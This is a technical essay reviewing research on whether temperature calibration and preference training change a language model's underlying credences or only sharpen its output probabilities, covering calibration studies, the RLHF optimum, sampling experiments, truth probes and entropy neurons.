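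A model can be well calibrated without distinguishing between questions. Lamb and colleagues imagine two answers, one right and one wrong, both with a confidence of 0.5. The confidence matches the accuracy but is useless for telling the answers apart. The same is true of a model that gives 0.75 to all 1,000 answers when 750 are right. Another model might give 0.95 to 500 answers, of which 475 are right, and 0.55 to the other 500, of which 275 are right. It is equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but its average log loss is 0.44 instead of 0.56 because it gives higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be right. A match with accuracy therefore can't by itself show that a number is the model's credence in a particular answer.

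### Correcting a forecaster

Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on 1,000 days, and it rains on 750 of them. A newspaper editor who has kept the records starts printing 75% whenever the forecaster says 90%. Readers get a better forecast, but the forecaster still thinks rain is 90% likely and would still bet accordingly. The 75% is the editor's credence, given what the forecaster says and how such forecasts have turned out.

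On one reading, temperature calibration is the same kind of correction. The researchers use labels from outside the model to work out how far to trust its output. This explains why the best temperature for the same model changes with the set of questions, just as an editor might discount the forecaster's winter forecasts more heavily than the summer ones. Dixon takes a similar view of his own method and disclaims access to a model's "true belief". The comparison doesn't require the model to have beliefs, since one can correct a thermometer that reads two degrees too high in the same way.

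Lamb and colleagues, by contrast, write that fitting a temperature "adjusts the model's beliefs to align with the uncertainty of the new domain". They may mean "beliefs" loosely. Taken literally, this implies that Llama's credence about *Fight Club* would fall from 0.85 to 0.75 when researchers swapped one set of labelled questions for the other, although nothing about the film or the network had changed.

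A better reading than the editor's is that the corrected confidence recovers what the model's own information supports. The labels contribute a single number, the temperature, and all the differences in confidence between questions come from the model. In the experiment with 100 categories of photographs, adjusting the temperature removed over 90% of the calibration error. That adjustment probably couldn't make the probabilities so accurate if the network contained no good information about its chances of being right.

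People can misuse a scale in the same way. The forecaster might say "90%" out of habit but risk no more than $3 to win $1 on rain. In that case the forecaster's credence was 75% all along, and the editor has translated the announcement rather than corrected a mistake. We can learn this from the bets but not from the rainfall records, which would be the same whether the forecaster was overconfident or just spoke in inflated numbers. Likewise, we can't learn from a model's record of right and wrong answers whether its credence was 0.75 before the correction. We would need to know whether it hedges and draws conclusions like someone with a credence of 0.75 or someone with a credence of 0.90.

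What someone believes can also differ from what their information supports. A detective may have every clue needed to identify the thief and still suspect the wrong person. If Xie and colleagues are right that a model's hidden state predicts some of its mistakes, then the model's information supports lower confidence on some tokens than its output shows. That would be a reason to call the output overconfident, but it wouldn't show that the model held the lower confidence. The second reading therefore works better as an account of the credence a model ought to have than of the credence it has, and even then the answer depends on which questions were used to fit the temperature.

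### Does it matter that the model never receives the correction?

Like any other output probability, the corrected 0.75 isn't fed back into the network. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, something is a model's belief only if the model uses it to produce its output, so the 0.75 isn't a belief of the network.

One could reply that the corrected confidence does affect what a larger system does. Guo and colleagues suggest that an automated diagnosis system should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. If the threshold is 0.80 and the correction lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.75, the system calls the doctor instead of issuing the diagnosis, so the whole system seems to act on 0.75.

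But for a yes-or-no diagnosis, an engineer could get the same behaviour by leaving the probabilities uncorrected and raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.94. At T = 2, an uncorrected probability of 0.94 becomes 0.80, so both versions of the system would send the same patients to the doctor. These decisions could reflect either lower confidence or more caution, so they can't show that the system's credence is 0.75 rather than 0.90.

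Moving the correction inside the model wouldn't settle the question either. An engineer could build T = 2 into the weights by rescaling the last layer. The correction would then be part of the model, but the earlier layers would compute exactly what they did before. It would be odd if this gave the model a new belief when dividing the logits afterwards did not. The answer seems to depend on whether the rest of the model's processing uses the lower confidence. Retraining the weights, as CALM does, could bring that about, but a lower calibration error alone wouldn't show that it had.

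## Does preference training change what a model believes, or only sharpen its output?

Preference training changes a network's weights, so it could change the model's beliefs, which dividing the logits by a temperature can't do. But its effects often look like those of a lower temperature. Suppose a base model answers Yes 80% of the time when asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and after preference training it answers Yes 94% of the time, with the temperature at 1 throughout. Halving the base model's temperature would also have raised the rate from 80% to 94%. The training may have made the model more confident that Fincher directed the film, or only taught it to give its most likely answer more often.

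### What reward training aims for

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical procedure. Crowdworkers chatted with an AI assistant and chose the better of two possible responses at each step. The researchers trained a separate network, the preference model, to predict these choices. They then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, using the preference model's score for each response as the reward.

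Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability for a complete response y, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. If β sets the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the starting one. To find the best possible model, move the reward inside the logarithm:

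$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Divide it by its total, Z, and call the result $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \qquad\qquad J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on the trained model, and a divergence is never negative. J is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The ideal trained model multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate preference model, has an optimum of the same form, though real training only approximates it.

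For any two responses a and b, the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

So reward adds an amount to the log-odds, as evidence does under Bayes' rule, whereas temperature divides them. The formula therefore doesn't make reward training a form of sharpening, though the two can have the same effect in a particular case. If the reward for Yes exceeds the reward for No by β ln 4, a model that gave Yes a probability of 0.80 moves to 0.94, as it would if the temperature were halved. But a model that started at 0.50 moves to 0.80, and halving the temperature would have left it at 0.50.

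Preference training resembles Bayes' rule, but whether it teaches the model about the world depends on what raters reward. If they reward true answers, the reward contains information about who directed the film. If they reward politeness or agreement, the log-odds shift in the same way, but the shift has nothing to do with who directed it.

The formula also shows how a mild preference can become near-certainty. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of raters' choices, sets the difference in reward between responses a and b equal to the log-odds that a rater prefers a. Suppose the two responses start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer a. With β = 1, the trained model produces response a 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to one, and it produces response a 98% of the time.

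Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, think this kind of overshoot explains why preference training harms calibration. In their account, a model that has learned to strongly favor one of two responses also strongly favors one option in a multiple-choice question, whether or not it is right.

### A taste for familiar text

Raters may also cause sharpening more directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias. Since base models give familiar text a high probability, they write the reward as the response's true merit plus a bonus for its base log-probability, leaving aside noise:

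$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum turns the bonus into a power of the base probability, because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln\pi_0}$ is $\pi_0^{\alpha/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If all responses have equal merit, the last factor cancels, and the trained model is the base model with every probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. Applying a temperature of 1/(1 + α/β) to complete responses has the same effect.

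Suppose three equally good responses have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α equals β, so the power is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Sampling the trained model at T = 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results, which recovers the base model's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Now suppose the third response is better than the others, and its extra reward multiplies its weight by ten before normalising. The weights become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.10, and the probabilities 0.65, 0.16 and 0.18. At T = 2 the probabilities are 0.49, 0.25 and 0.26. The third response is now more likely than the second at every temperature. To restore the base model's order, we would have to know which response received the extra reward and remove that reward.

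To test for typicality bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the response that a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimated α was 0.57 using one large base model and 0.65 using another.

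These figures are evidence that the bias exists, but they don't measure the power in the formula. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The power also depends on β, which the developer chooses.

Typicality bias matters most when raters see no other difference between responses, as may happen with two decent jokes. On a factual question, a right answer should get a higher reward than a wrong one, unless the raters can't tell which is right. In that case, the bias would favour whichever answer the base model already gave a higher probability. Training could then make the model more confident on questions where the raters' choices contained no information about the truth.

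### When one temperature seemed to be enough

Early evidence suggested that preference training mostly sharpened the output. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options by letter. In a quick side experiment, they tested a model trained as Bai and colleagues describe. It looked badly overconfident, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations. At that temperature, a probability of 0.95 on one of two options falls to 0.76.

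The same temperature worked for all three, which is striking because a fitted temperature often depends on the questions used to fit it. If preference training had raised every base probability to a power of about 2.5, we would expect a single temperature to undo it everywhere. Kadavath and colleagues also cite Bai and colleagues, who found that preference-trained models' scores on a test of gender bias were very similar to those of an ordinary language model run at a lower temperature.

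Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature couldn't repair. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 also became less well calibrated after training on human feedback. Kadavath and colleagues had published their observation of the problem a year earlier, though Xiao and colleagues describe OpenAI's as the first. The GPT-4 result showed that the problem persisted in a much more capable model, but we can't tell from a loss of calibration alone whether a single temperature setting would undo it.

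Earlier evidence suggested that preference training does more than sharpen a model's output. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, it improved large models' scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and the improvement grew with model size. Sharpening alone couldn't have done this, so the training must have reordered some of the answers.

That doesn't prove that the models' beliefs changed. On a range of other tests, preference training raised the larger models' scores when the prompt contained no worked examples, but made little difference when it did. The base models seem to have already had much of the relevant knowledge, but needed examples to produce the right kind of answer. Preference training may have made those examples unnecessary. The TruthfulQA improvement could have a similar cause: a base model may favour a misconception because people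 often write it, while preference training teaches the model to give the true answer that users want.

### Retraining against rescaling

Later studies compared changing the temperature with further training. Xiao and colleagues took four preference-trained models, chosen because they were poorly calibrated, and fine-tuned each on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They used ordinary log loss on the letter of the right answer and called the method calibration-aware fine-tuning. For comparison, they fitted a temperature to each original model. They tested both corrections on 2,000 similar questions.

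The table gives two kinds of calibration error. The first covers only the model's favoured option. The second compares the probability of every letter with how often that letter is correct.

| Model | Favoured option: uncorrected | Temperature | Fine-tuning | Every option: uncorrected | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.095 | 0.034 | 0.058 |
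| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.087 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.091 | 0.040 | 0.071 |

For all four models, fine-tuning did better by the first measure and temperature did better by the second. For favoured options on a separate set of science questions, fine-tuning was much better for OLMo and Mistral, temperature was better for Vicuna, and there was almost no difference for Llama.

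It is also unclear how much of the error temperature cannot correct. For the same Llama model, the temperature that Jin and colleagues fitted on similar questions left an error of only 0.022, compared with 0.113 for Xiao and colleagues. The two groups used different questions, and Xiao and colleagues fitted the temperature by minimising calibration error rather than log loss. Such choices evidently matter a great deal, so the 0.113 is poor evidence that preference training changed Llama in a way that no temperature could undo.

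Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by between one and four percentage points, which changing the temperature could not have done with single-letter options. Training on the text of the questions as well raised Llama's accuracy on similar questions from 62% to 83%, but left its calibration error at 0.090. Since the models learned new things from the labelled questions, we can't infer what they believed before training from their probabilities afterwards.

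When GPT-4 compared the fine-tuned models' responses with the originals, it rated the fine-tuned version better between 46% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. The fine-tuned models had lost much of their overconfidence but kept most of what made their responses appealing. The overconfidence therefore seems to be largely a side effect of preference training, and not necessary for pleasing people.

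Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) ran a different kind of experiment in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They asked 12 post-trained models for random numbers, such as one number from a Poisson distribution with a given average. They sampled 1,000 answers to each prompt and compared them with the requested distribution. "Calibration" in their title means how closely the answers match that distribution, not how accurate they are.

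A further test used seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. Qwen3-14B's typical error, measured relative to the width of the target distribution, fell from 0.246 at T = 1 to 0.209 at T = 3. At T = 3, however, none of the 12 models gave a valid number more than 30% of the time. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on other families of distributions reduced its error to about 0.10 at T = 1 while keeping nearly all its answers valid.

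Baldelli and colleagues also gave temperature an unfair advantage by picking the best setting for each prompt after seeing the results. Even then, 10 of the 12 models did worse than both of their fine-tuned versions. The exceptions were Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B, each the smallest model in its family, and most of Qwen3-0.6B's answers weren't valid numbers at any temperature.

This experiment doesn't isolate preference training, since it has no base models for comparison, but it suggests that a model's output probabilities can change a lot without a large change in belief. One version of the fine-tuning took only 189 training steps on made-up number prompts. It raised the number of first tokens Qwen3-14B needed to cover 90% of the probability on open-ended requests, such as "name a random city", from about 4 to about 540. The 12 models' average score on TruthfulQA barely moved. The training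 did hurt arithmetic, but it's hard to see why learning to imitate a random number generator would change a model's beliefs about cities.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that the gap between the distributions models describe and those they sample from is too large to close by changing the temperature. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and asked 200 times at T = 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time.

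A's logit was 14.75 higher than B's, whereas a 70/30 split needs a gap of only 0.85. Producing that split would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2, and at that setting B would still appear only about once in 1,600 answers. Without the instruction, A's logit was 6.5 higher, so asking for a 70/30 split more than doubled the gap instead of shrinking it.

Jang and colleagues compared a model's output with a target distribution, measuring error as the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match. Across five target distributions, eight ways of asking for a single draw gave average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. When the model listed 20 draws at once or wrote out the probabilities, the average error was 0.03. They conclude that the model retains information about the distribution but can't use it to make single draws. However, the prompt contained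 the target distribution, so the model could describe it by doing little more than copying.

Their survey experiment is a better test of knowledge, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. They took 100 questions from Pew Research Center polls and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, described by attributes such as age, income and political party. The combined answers had an average error of 0.46 compared with the real results. When GPT-4o was instead asked once for the population's distribution of answers, the error was 0.22. This direct estimate was more accurate than the simulated respondents even on the 25 questions where it did worst.

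In a repeated test, the model gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 of 100 combinations of person and question. This consistency may be appropriate when the model is playing one person, since real people also tend to repeat their opinions. The problem is treating that answer as a random draw from everyone with the same age, income and party.

On 13 of the questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the error only slightly, from 0.479 to 0.463. Varying the wording of the question and the order of the options reduced it to 0.374. For two open-weight models, this variation also brought each model's combined answers closer to the distribution it had described. For Qwen3-8B, the distance fell from 0.507 to 0.291. This is part of the convergence that the fixed-state view predicts. But the models were describing public opinion, so their descriptions don't show how confident they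 were in any answer of their own. Spreading out nearly identical answers will also usually bring them closer to a spread-out description.

Zhang and colleagues recover variety with verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several responses and their probabilities. Asked five times for a joke about coffee, a post-trained model may tell the same one each time, so the method asks for five jokes at once. Their theory is that a sharpened model still gives its most likely response, but the most likely response to this request is a varied list that resembles what the base model learned. In creative writing, the method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. This shows that preference training leaves much of the base model's range intact. It doesn't show that preference training also preserves degrees of belief, since jokes are neither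 true nor false.

To find out where the loss of variety comes from, Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The average error in sampling from stated distributions rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the error rose at every stage:

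| OLMo-2 version | Average sampling error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example conversations | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After rewards for checkably correct answers | 0.442 |

More training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further to predict text, much of it code, had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than its base model's 0.203.

These comparisons also suggest that typicality bias isn't the whole explanation. Training on example conversations, which involves no rater preferences, raised OLMo-2's error almost as much as DPO did. Mistral's developers say their instruction-tuned model had received only that kind of training, and its error more than doubled.

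### Too varied as well as too uniform

If post-training only sharpened a model's output, we wouldn't expect the output to be more varied than human writing. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found cases where it is. They measured how often two independent responses to the same prompt match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities:

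$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2$$

For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance that two independent samples match is 0.46. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities, as in the typicality example, raises it to 0.65. The ratio of a model's figure to the human figure is above 1 if the model's responses are too similar to one another and below 1 if they are too varied.

Four small instruction-tuned models answered three large opinion surveys, each answering as a member of a particular demographic group. Three models were too uniform on every survey, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B came close to the human level. The models then wrote programs, whose structure was compared with that of human solutions. The two Gemma models were again too uniform, but both Qwen models were too varied. The ratios for the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

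Qwen3.5-4B's output was therefore less varied than people's on surveys and more varied on programs. Matching human variety would take a higher temperature for the surveys and probably a lower one for the programs, so no one setting would suit both. However, some of the extra variety in the model's programs may come from mistakes. The human programs were all accepted solutions, while the model's only had to be valid Python, and wrong programs can differ from each other in many ways.

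Training on human responses moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started near that level, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues prove that training on a limited number of examples has no built-in tendency towards too much or too little variety. The outcome depends on the model's starting probabilities and the data. Their results include no base models for comparison, so we can't tell which earlier stage of training caused either problem.

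### Sharper expression, changed belief or a choice of response?

If preference training leaves a model's beliefs intact and only sharpens its output, a single temperature should recover the base model's probabilities on every subject. The model that Kadavath and colleagues tested comes closest to fitting this prediction, since T = 2.5 worked on three evaluations. Later results fit less well, but most of them don't test the prediction directly. Xiao and colleagues compared the rescaled probabilities with correct answers, Baldelli and colleagues compared them with requested distributions, and Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people. A model could fail all three comparisons because its base model would have failed them too.

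A direct test would use a base model and its post-trained version on thousands of questions with two one-token answers. With typicality bias included, the formula for the optimum predicts

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Big)\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r_{\text{true}}(a)-r_{\text{true}}(b)}{\beta}$$

Plotting the trained model's log-odds against the base model's, with one point for each question, can show whether training only sharpened the output. If it did, the points will lie on a straight line through zero, and the slope will be the temperature that undoes the sharpening. Points off the line are questions where training favoured one answer for some other reason. The test needs many questions because a rise from 0.80 to 0.94 on the *Fight Club* question alone could come from either cause.

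Some of those other reasons might be changes of belief. Better accuracy isn't enough to establish one, because a model may have learned only what kind of answer people want. A changed belief should also affect answers to related questions. Suppose that a base model names David Lynch as the director of *Fight Club* and the trained model names David Fincher. If the belief changed, the trained model should also say that the film's director was born in Denver, Fincher's birthplace, rather than Missoula, Lynch's birthplace, even if nobody rewarded any answer about birthplaces. If only the answer to the original question changes, training has probably changed that response without changing what else the model represents about the film. None of these studies tested whether answers to related questions changed too, so the evidence that preference training changes particular beliefs about the world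 is weak.

A third possibility is that the output has become a choice of response and no longer reports a degree of belief. This fits GPT-4o's behaviour best. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of its answers. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of them. A preference for replying 42 to that kind of request explains this better than a 78% credence that a random number would be 42, which would have had to move to 37 when 42 was ruled out. Likewise, a model that treats a 70/30 instruction as a sign that A is the better answer will give A every time, just as someone guessing the flips of a coin biased towards heads should always say heads.

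Current post-trained models probably do some of each, but I expect choice of response to explain most of their extreme probabilities, because those probabilities depend so sharply on the request. It also explains why T = 2.5 could work well for one lightly trained model and fail as a general remedy. Multiple-choice questions have one right answer, so a model choosing its response will often favour the option it thinks most likely to be true, and its choices will look like sharpened beliefs. Requests for random numbers, opinions or programs have no single right answer, so the model's choices don't reflect its beliefs in the same way.

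On this view, a post-trained model may still have a credence that Fincher directed the film, but that credence need not equal 0.94 or any rescaled version of it. Raising the temperature would make the model depart from its preferred response more often, which is different from making it less sure.

Researchers could test this by holding the facts fixed and changing only what counts as a good response. Suppose a model's credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is 0.80. If asked for its best guess, it should output Yes nearly every time. If told to answer only when it is more than 90% sure, and otherwise to respond "I don't know", it should almost never output Yes. If the probability of Yes drops from near 1 to near 0 between these instructions while the model's stated confidence stays at about 80%, that probability reflects a policy for answering. Reading it as a credence would be much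 more plausible if it stayed near 0.80 under both instructions.

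## What changes inside the model and in its answers when only the temperature changes?

Unlike preference training, changing the temperature can affect only how the next token is sampled and, through the tokens already sampled, the text the network reads.

### What happens before temperature applies

A language model's layers pass information from earlier tokens to later ones but never backward (Levinstein and Herrmann, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023). After the last layer, the model scores the possible next tokens using only the list of numbers it has computed for the most recent token.

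Temperature is applied after the model computes its logits. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that the probabilities modern software reports can differ from the ones it samples with, because the reported ones come from the unscaled logits. In the *Fight Club* example, a user who samples at T = 0.5 could get Yes in 94% of replies while the software reports a probability of 0.80.

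Suppose a researcher records a network's internal activity after it has processed "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" but before it generates an answer. The recording will be the same at T = 0.1 and T = 2, because the model hasn't sampled a token yet. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies probes at this stage, the single pass over the prompt. One of its models, Qwen3-1.7B, has 28 layers and represents each token with 2,048 numbers. If those numbers contain a belief about the film, the temperature setting can't change it.

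### Have probes found beliefs there?

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe on LLaMA-30B, and neither reliably found beliefs. The first kind, trained on statements labelled true or false, failed on negated sentences. Adding negated statements from another subject to its training data raised its accuracy on negated sentences to only 53–63%.

The second kind, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It looks for a pattern of activity that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, with neither close to 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann found probes that met these conditions almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate. Most had only learned which sentences contained a negation.

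Even an accurate probe might not measure the model's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. Reversing the uncle's predictions gives excellent forecasts, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest accordingly. A probe likewise turns the network's activity into whatever numbers minimise the probe's errors.

This matters for the choice between 0.80 and 0.94. The simplest probes take a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and convert it to a probability with the same formula as a two-option softmax. Doubling the probe's weights and any added constant has the same effect as halving a temperature. Training sets the size of both by fitting the labels, so the probe's reading doesn't depend on the sampling temperature, but its scale comes from the same kind of fitting as temperature calibration.

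Later work gives better evidence that models use internal representations of truth. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave models pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the activity at one layer and token from the true statement's run into the false one's, and measured how far the model's verdict moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". This tests whether the model uses the activity, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying affected the verdict at almost the same layers and tokens in the base and instruction-tuned models, with correlations of at least 0.98.

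Du and colleagues also calculated the average difference in activity between true and false statements, which they call a truthfulness direction. It was very similar in base and post-trained models, and the direction from one could shift the other's verdicts. These results make it more plausible that a model has a stable internal state that temperature doesn't change. But the statements tested were simple and plainly true or false, so the results don't show whether that state comes in degrees, or which degree would count as 0.80.

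### How the drawn text gets back in

To see how much the drawn text can matter, suppose a model writes one line of reasoning before it answers the *Fight Club* question. With probability 0.6 it writes line A, which recalls the film's credits, and it then answers Yes with probability 0.9. With probability 0.4 it writes line B, which mixes up two films, and it then answers Yes with probability 0.2. At T = 1, the overall probability of Yes is

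$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

Now change the temperature for the reasoning only, and keep drawing the final answer at T = 1:

| Temperature for the reasoning | Probability of line A | Overall probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

In this way, temperature can even change which answer is more likely, which it can't do when the model chooses between two single tokens. If line A had a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.6, the probability of Yes would be 0.515 at T = 1, 0.48 at T = 0.5 and 0.20 near T = 0.

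The average probability of Yes over many runs rises from 0.62 to 0.68 because lowering the temperature makes line A more common. This does not show a change of belief, because the model's response to each line stays the same. In any one run, it gives Yes a probability of 0.9 after line A and 0.2 after the other line. An experimenter who pastes line A into the prompt will get 0.9 whatever temperature produced the line.

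Line A isn't evidence in the usual sense, because the model wrote it and has learned nothing new about the film. So it isn't quite right to say that the model has the same dispositions and different evidence. Writing the line is more like working a problem out on paper. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, and writing out a step lets it use the result later. People also change their minds by thinking something through, and chance can affect which thoughts occur to them. A model that goes from 0.62 before it reasons to 0.9 after line A may well have changed its mind in that sense. Line A produced the change, although temperature made it more likely.

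Experiments confirm that the text drawn at different temperatures changes the network's later predictions. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) let models reason at various temperatures but always measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities before applying the temperature. On easy and medium questions, this entropy rose with the sampling temperature, and much faster in solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The sampled text must have caused the rise, because the entropy measured this way can't depend on temperature when the text is fixed. Bad steps in the wrong solutions may have made the model less certain, or may have resulted from its uncertainty.

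*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tracked entropy through individual texts written by the Llama-3.1-70B base model. As a text went on, entropy fell at low temperatures, stayed about level at T = 1 and rose at a high temperature. If the predictions hadn't changed, a constant temperature would have given the same entropy at every step, so the text itself must have been affecting the predictions.

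G. and Lindsey traced part of this effect to an internal surprise signal, which tracks how unlikely the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. Changing this signal changed the entropy of later predictions. They could also read the entropy from the network's activity, but altering that activity had little effect.

A low temperature can make a model's predictions more certain by filling the text with unsurprising tokens. But a model can be certain of the next token without being certain of a fact. Partway through the name "David Fincher", for example, it may be nearly certain how the name ends even if it is unsure that Fincher directed the film.

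### The same prediction with more or less evidence behind it

A credence also doesn't show how much evidence it would take to change it. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 may both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. If both started by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, one more head moves the first person to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

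Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction a belief's content, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure weight, they gave models evidence about a coin with a proportion π of heads, followed by m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads. They then estimated how much the model's later prediction depended on each:

$$p_{\text{later}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa \qquad\qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

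Here a is the influence of the old evidence, S is the influence of the new, and w is the weight. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 0.78 and S is 0.195, so w is 64.

Li and colleagues' measure suggests how temperature would affect a one-token prediction, though they didn't vary temperature themselves. Near even odds, halving the temperature roughly doubles both a and S, so their ratio stays the same and the weight is still 64. More evidence for the prediction would have raised the weight.

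The study also weakens the case that models have one underlying credence. A list of 64 tosses and a summary of how many were heads should each count as 64 observations. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the list counted as between 20 and 53 observations and the summary as between 9 and 151, and the larger models came no closer to 64. Llama-3.1-8B also relied on different evidence depending on the question. When it continued a sequence of tosses, its probability of heads closely followed a list of 64 earlier tosses but barely changed with a stated rate. When it was asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, its answer followed the stated rate and barely changed with the list.

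Written reasoning removed much of this inconsistency. When the models first wrote out the counts, 64 observations were worth between 58 and 67 in either form. Their answers followed the written counts even when the counts were wrong. A miscount sampled at a high temperature could therefore affect everything the model later says about the coin, including how it responds to new tosses.

### A temperature inside the network

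Networks can also adjust how sharp their own predictions are. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, units in the last layer that change how spread out the next-token probabilities are while mostly preserving the tokens' ranking.

Entropy neurons affect the logits indirectly. Before a network computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm rescales the list of numbers they are computed from to a standard size. Some directions in that list have almost no effect on the logits. An entropy neuron writes a large value in one of those directions, so LayerNorm shrinks the whole list more, including the parts that do affect the logits.

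Suppose, to simplify, that the list is (3, 4, 0), that the logits ignore the third number, and that LayerNorm just divides by the length of the list, which is 5. If an entropy neuron changes the third number to 12, the length becomes 13. After the division, the first two numbers, and therefore the logits, are 5/13 as large as they would have been. This has the same effect as a temperature of 2.6, and would lower the probability of Yes over No from 0.80 to 0.63.

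To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activity of individual neurons in GPT-2 Small with its average value, once with LayerNorm responding as usual and once with its scaling held fixed. Fixing the scaling made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of their effect, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in several other models, the largest being Llama 2 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) also supports the explanation, reporting that disabling the same entropy neurons had almost no effect in versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm.

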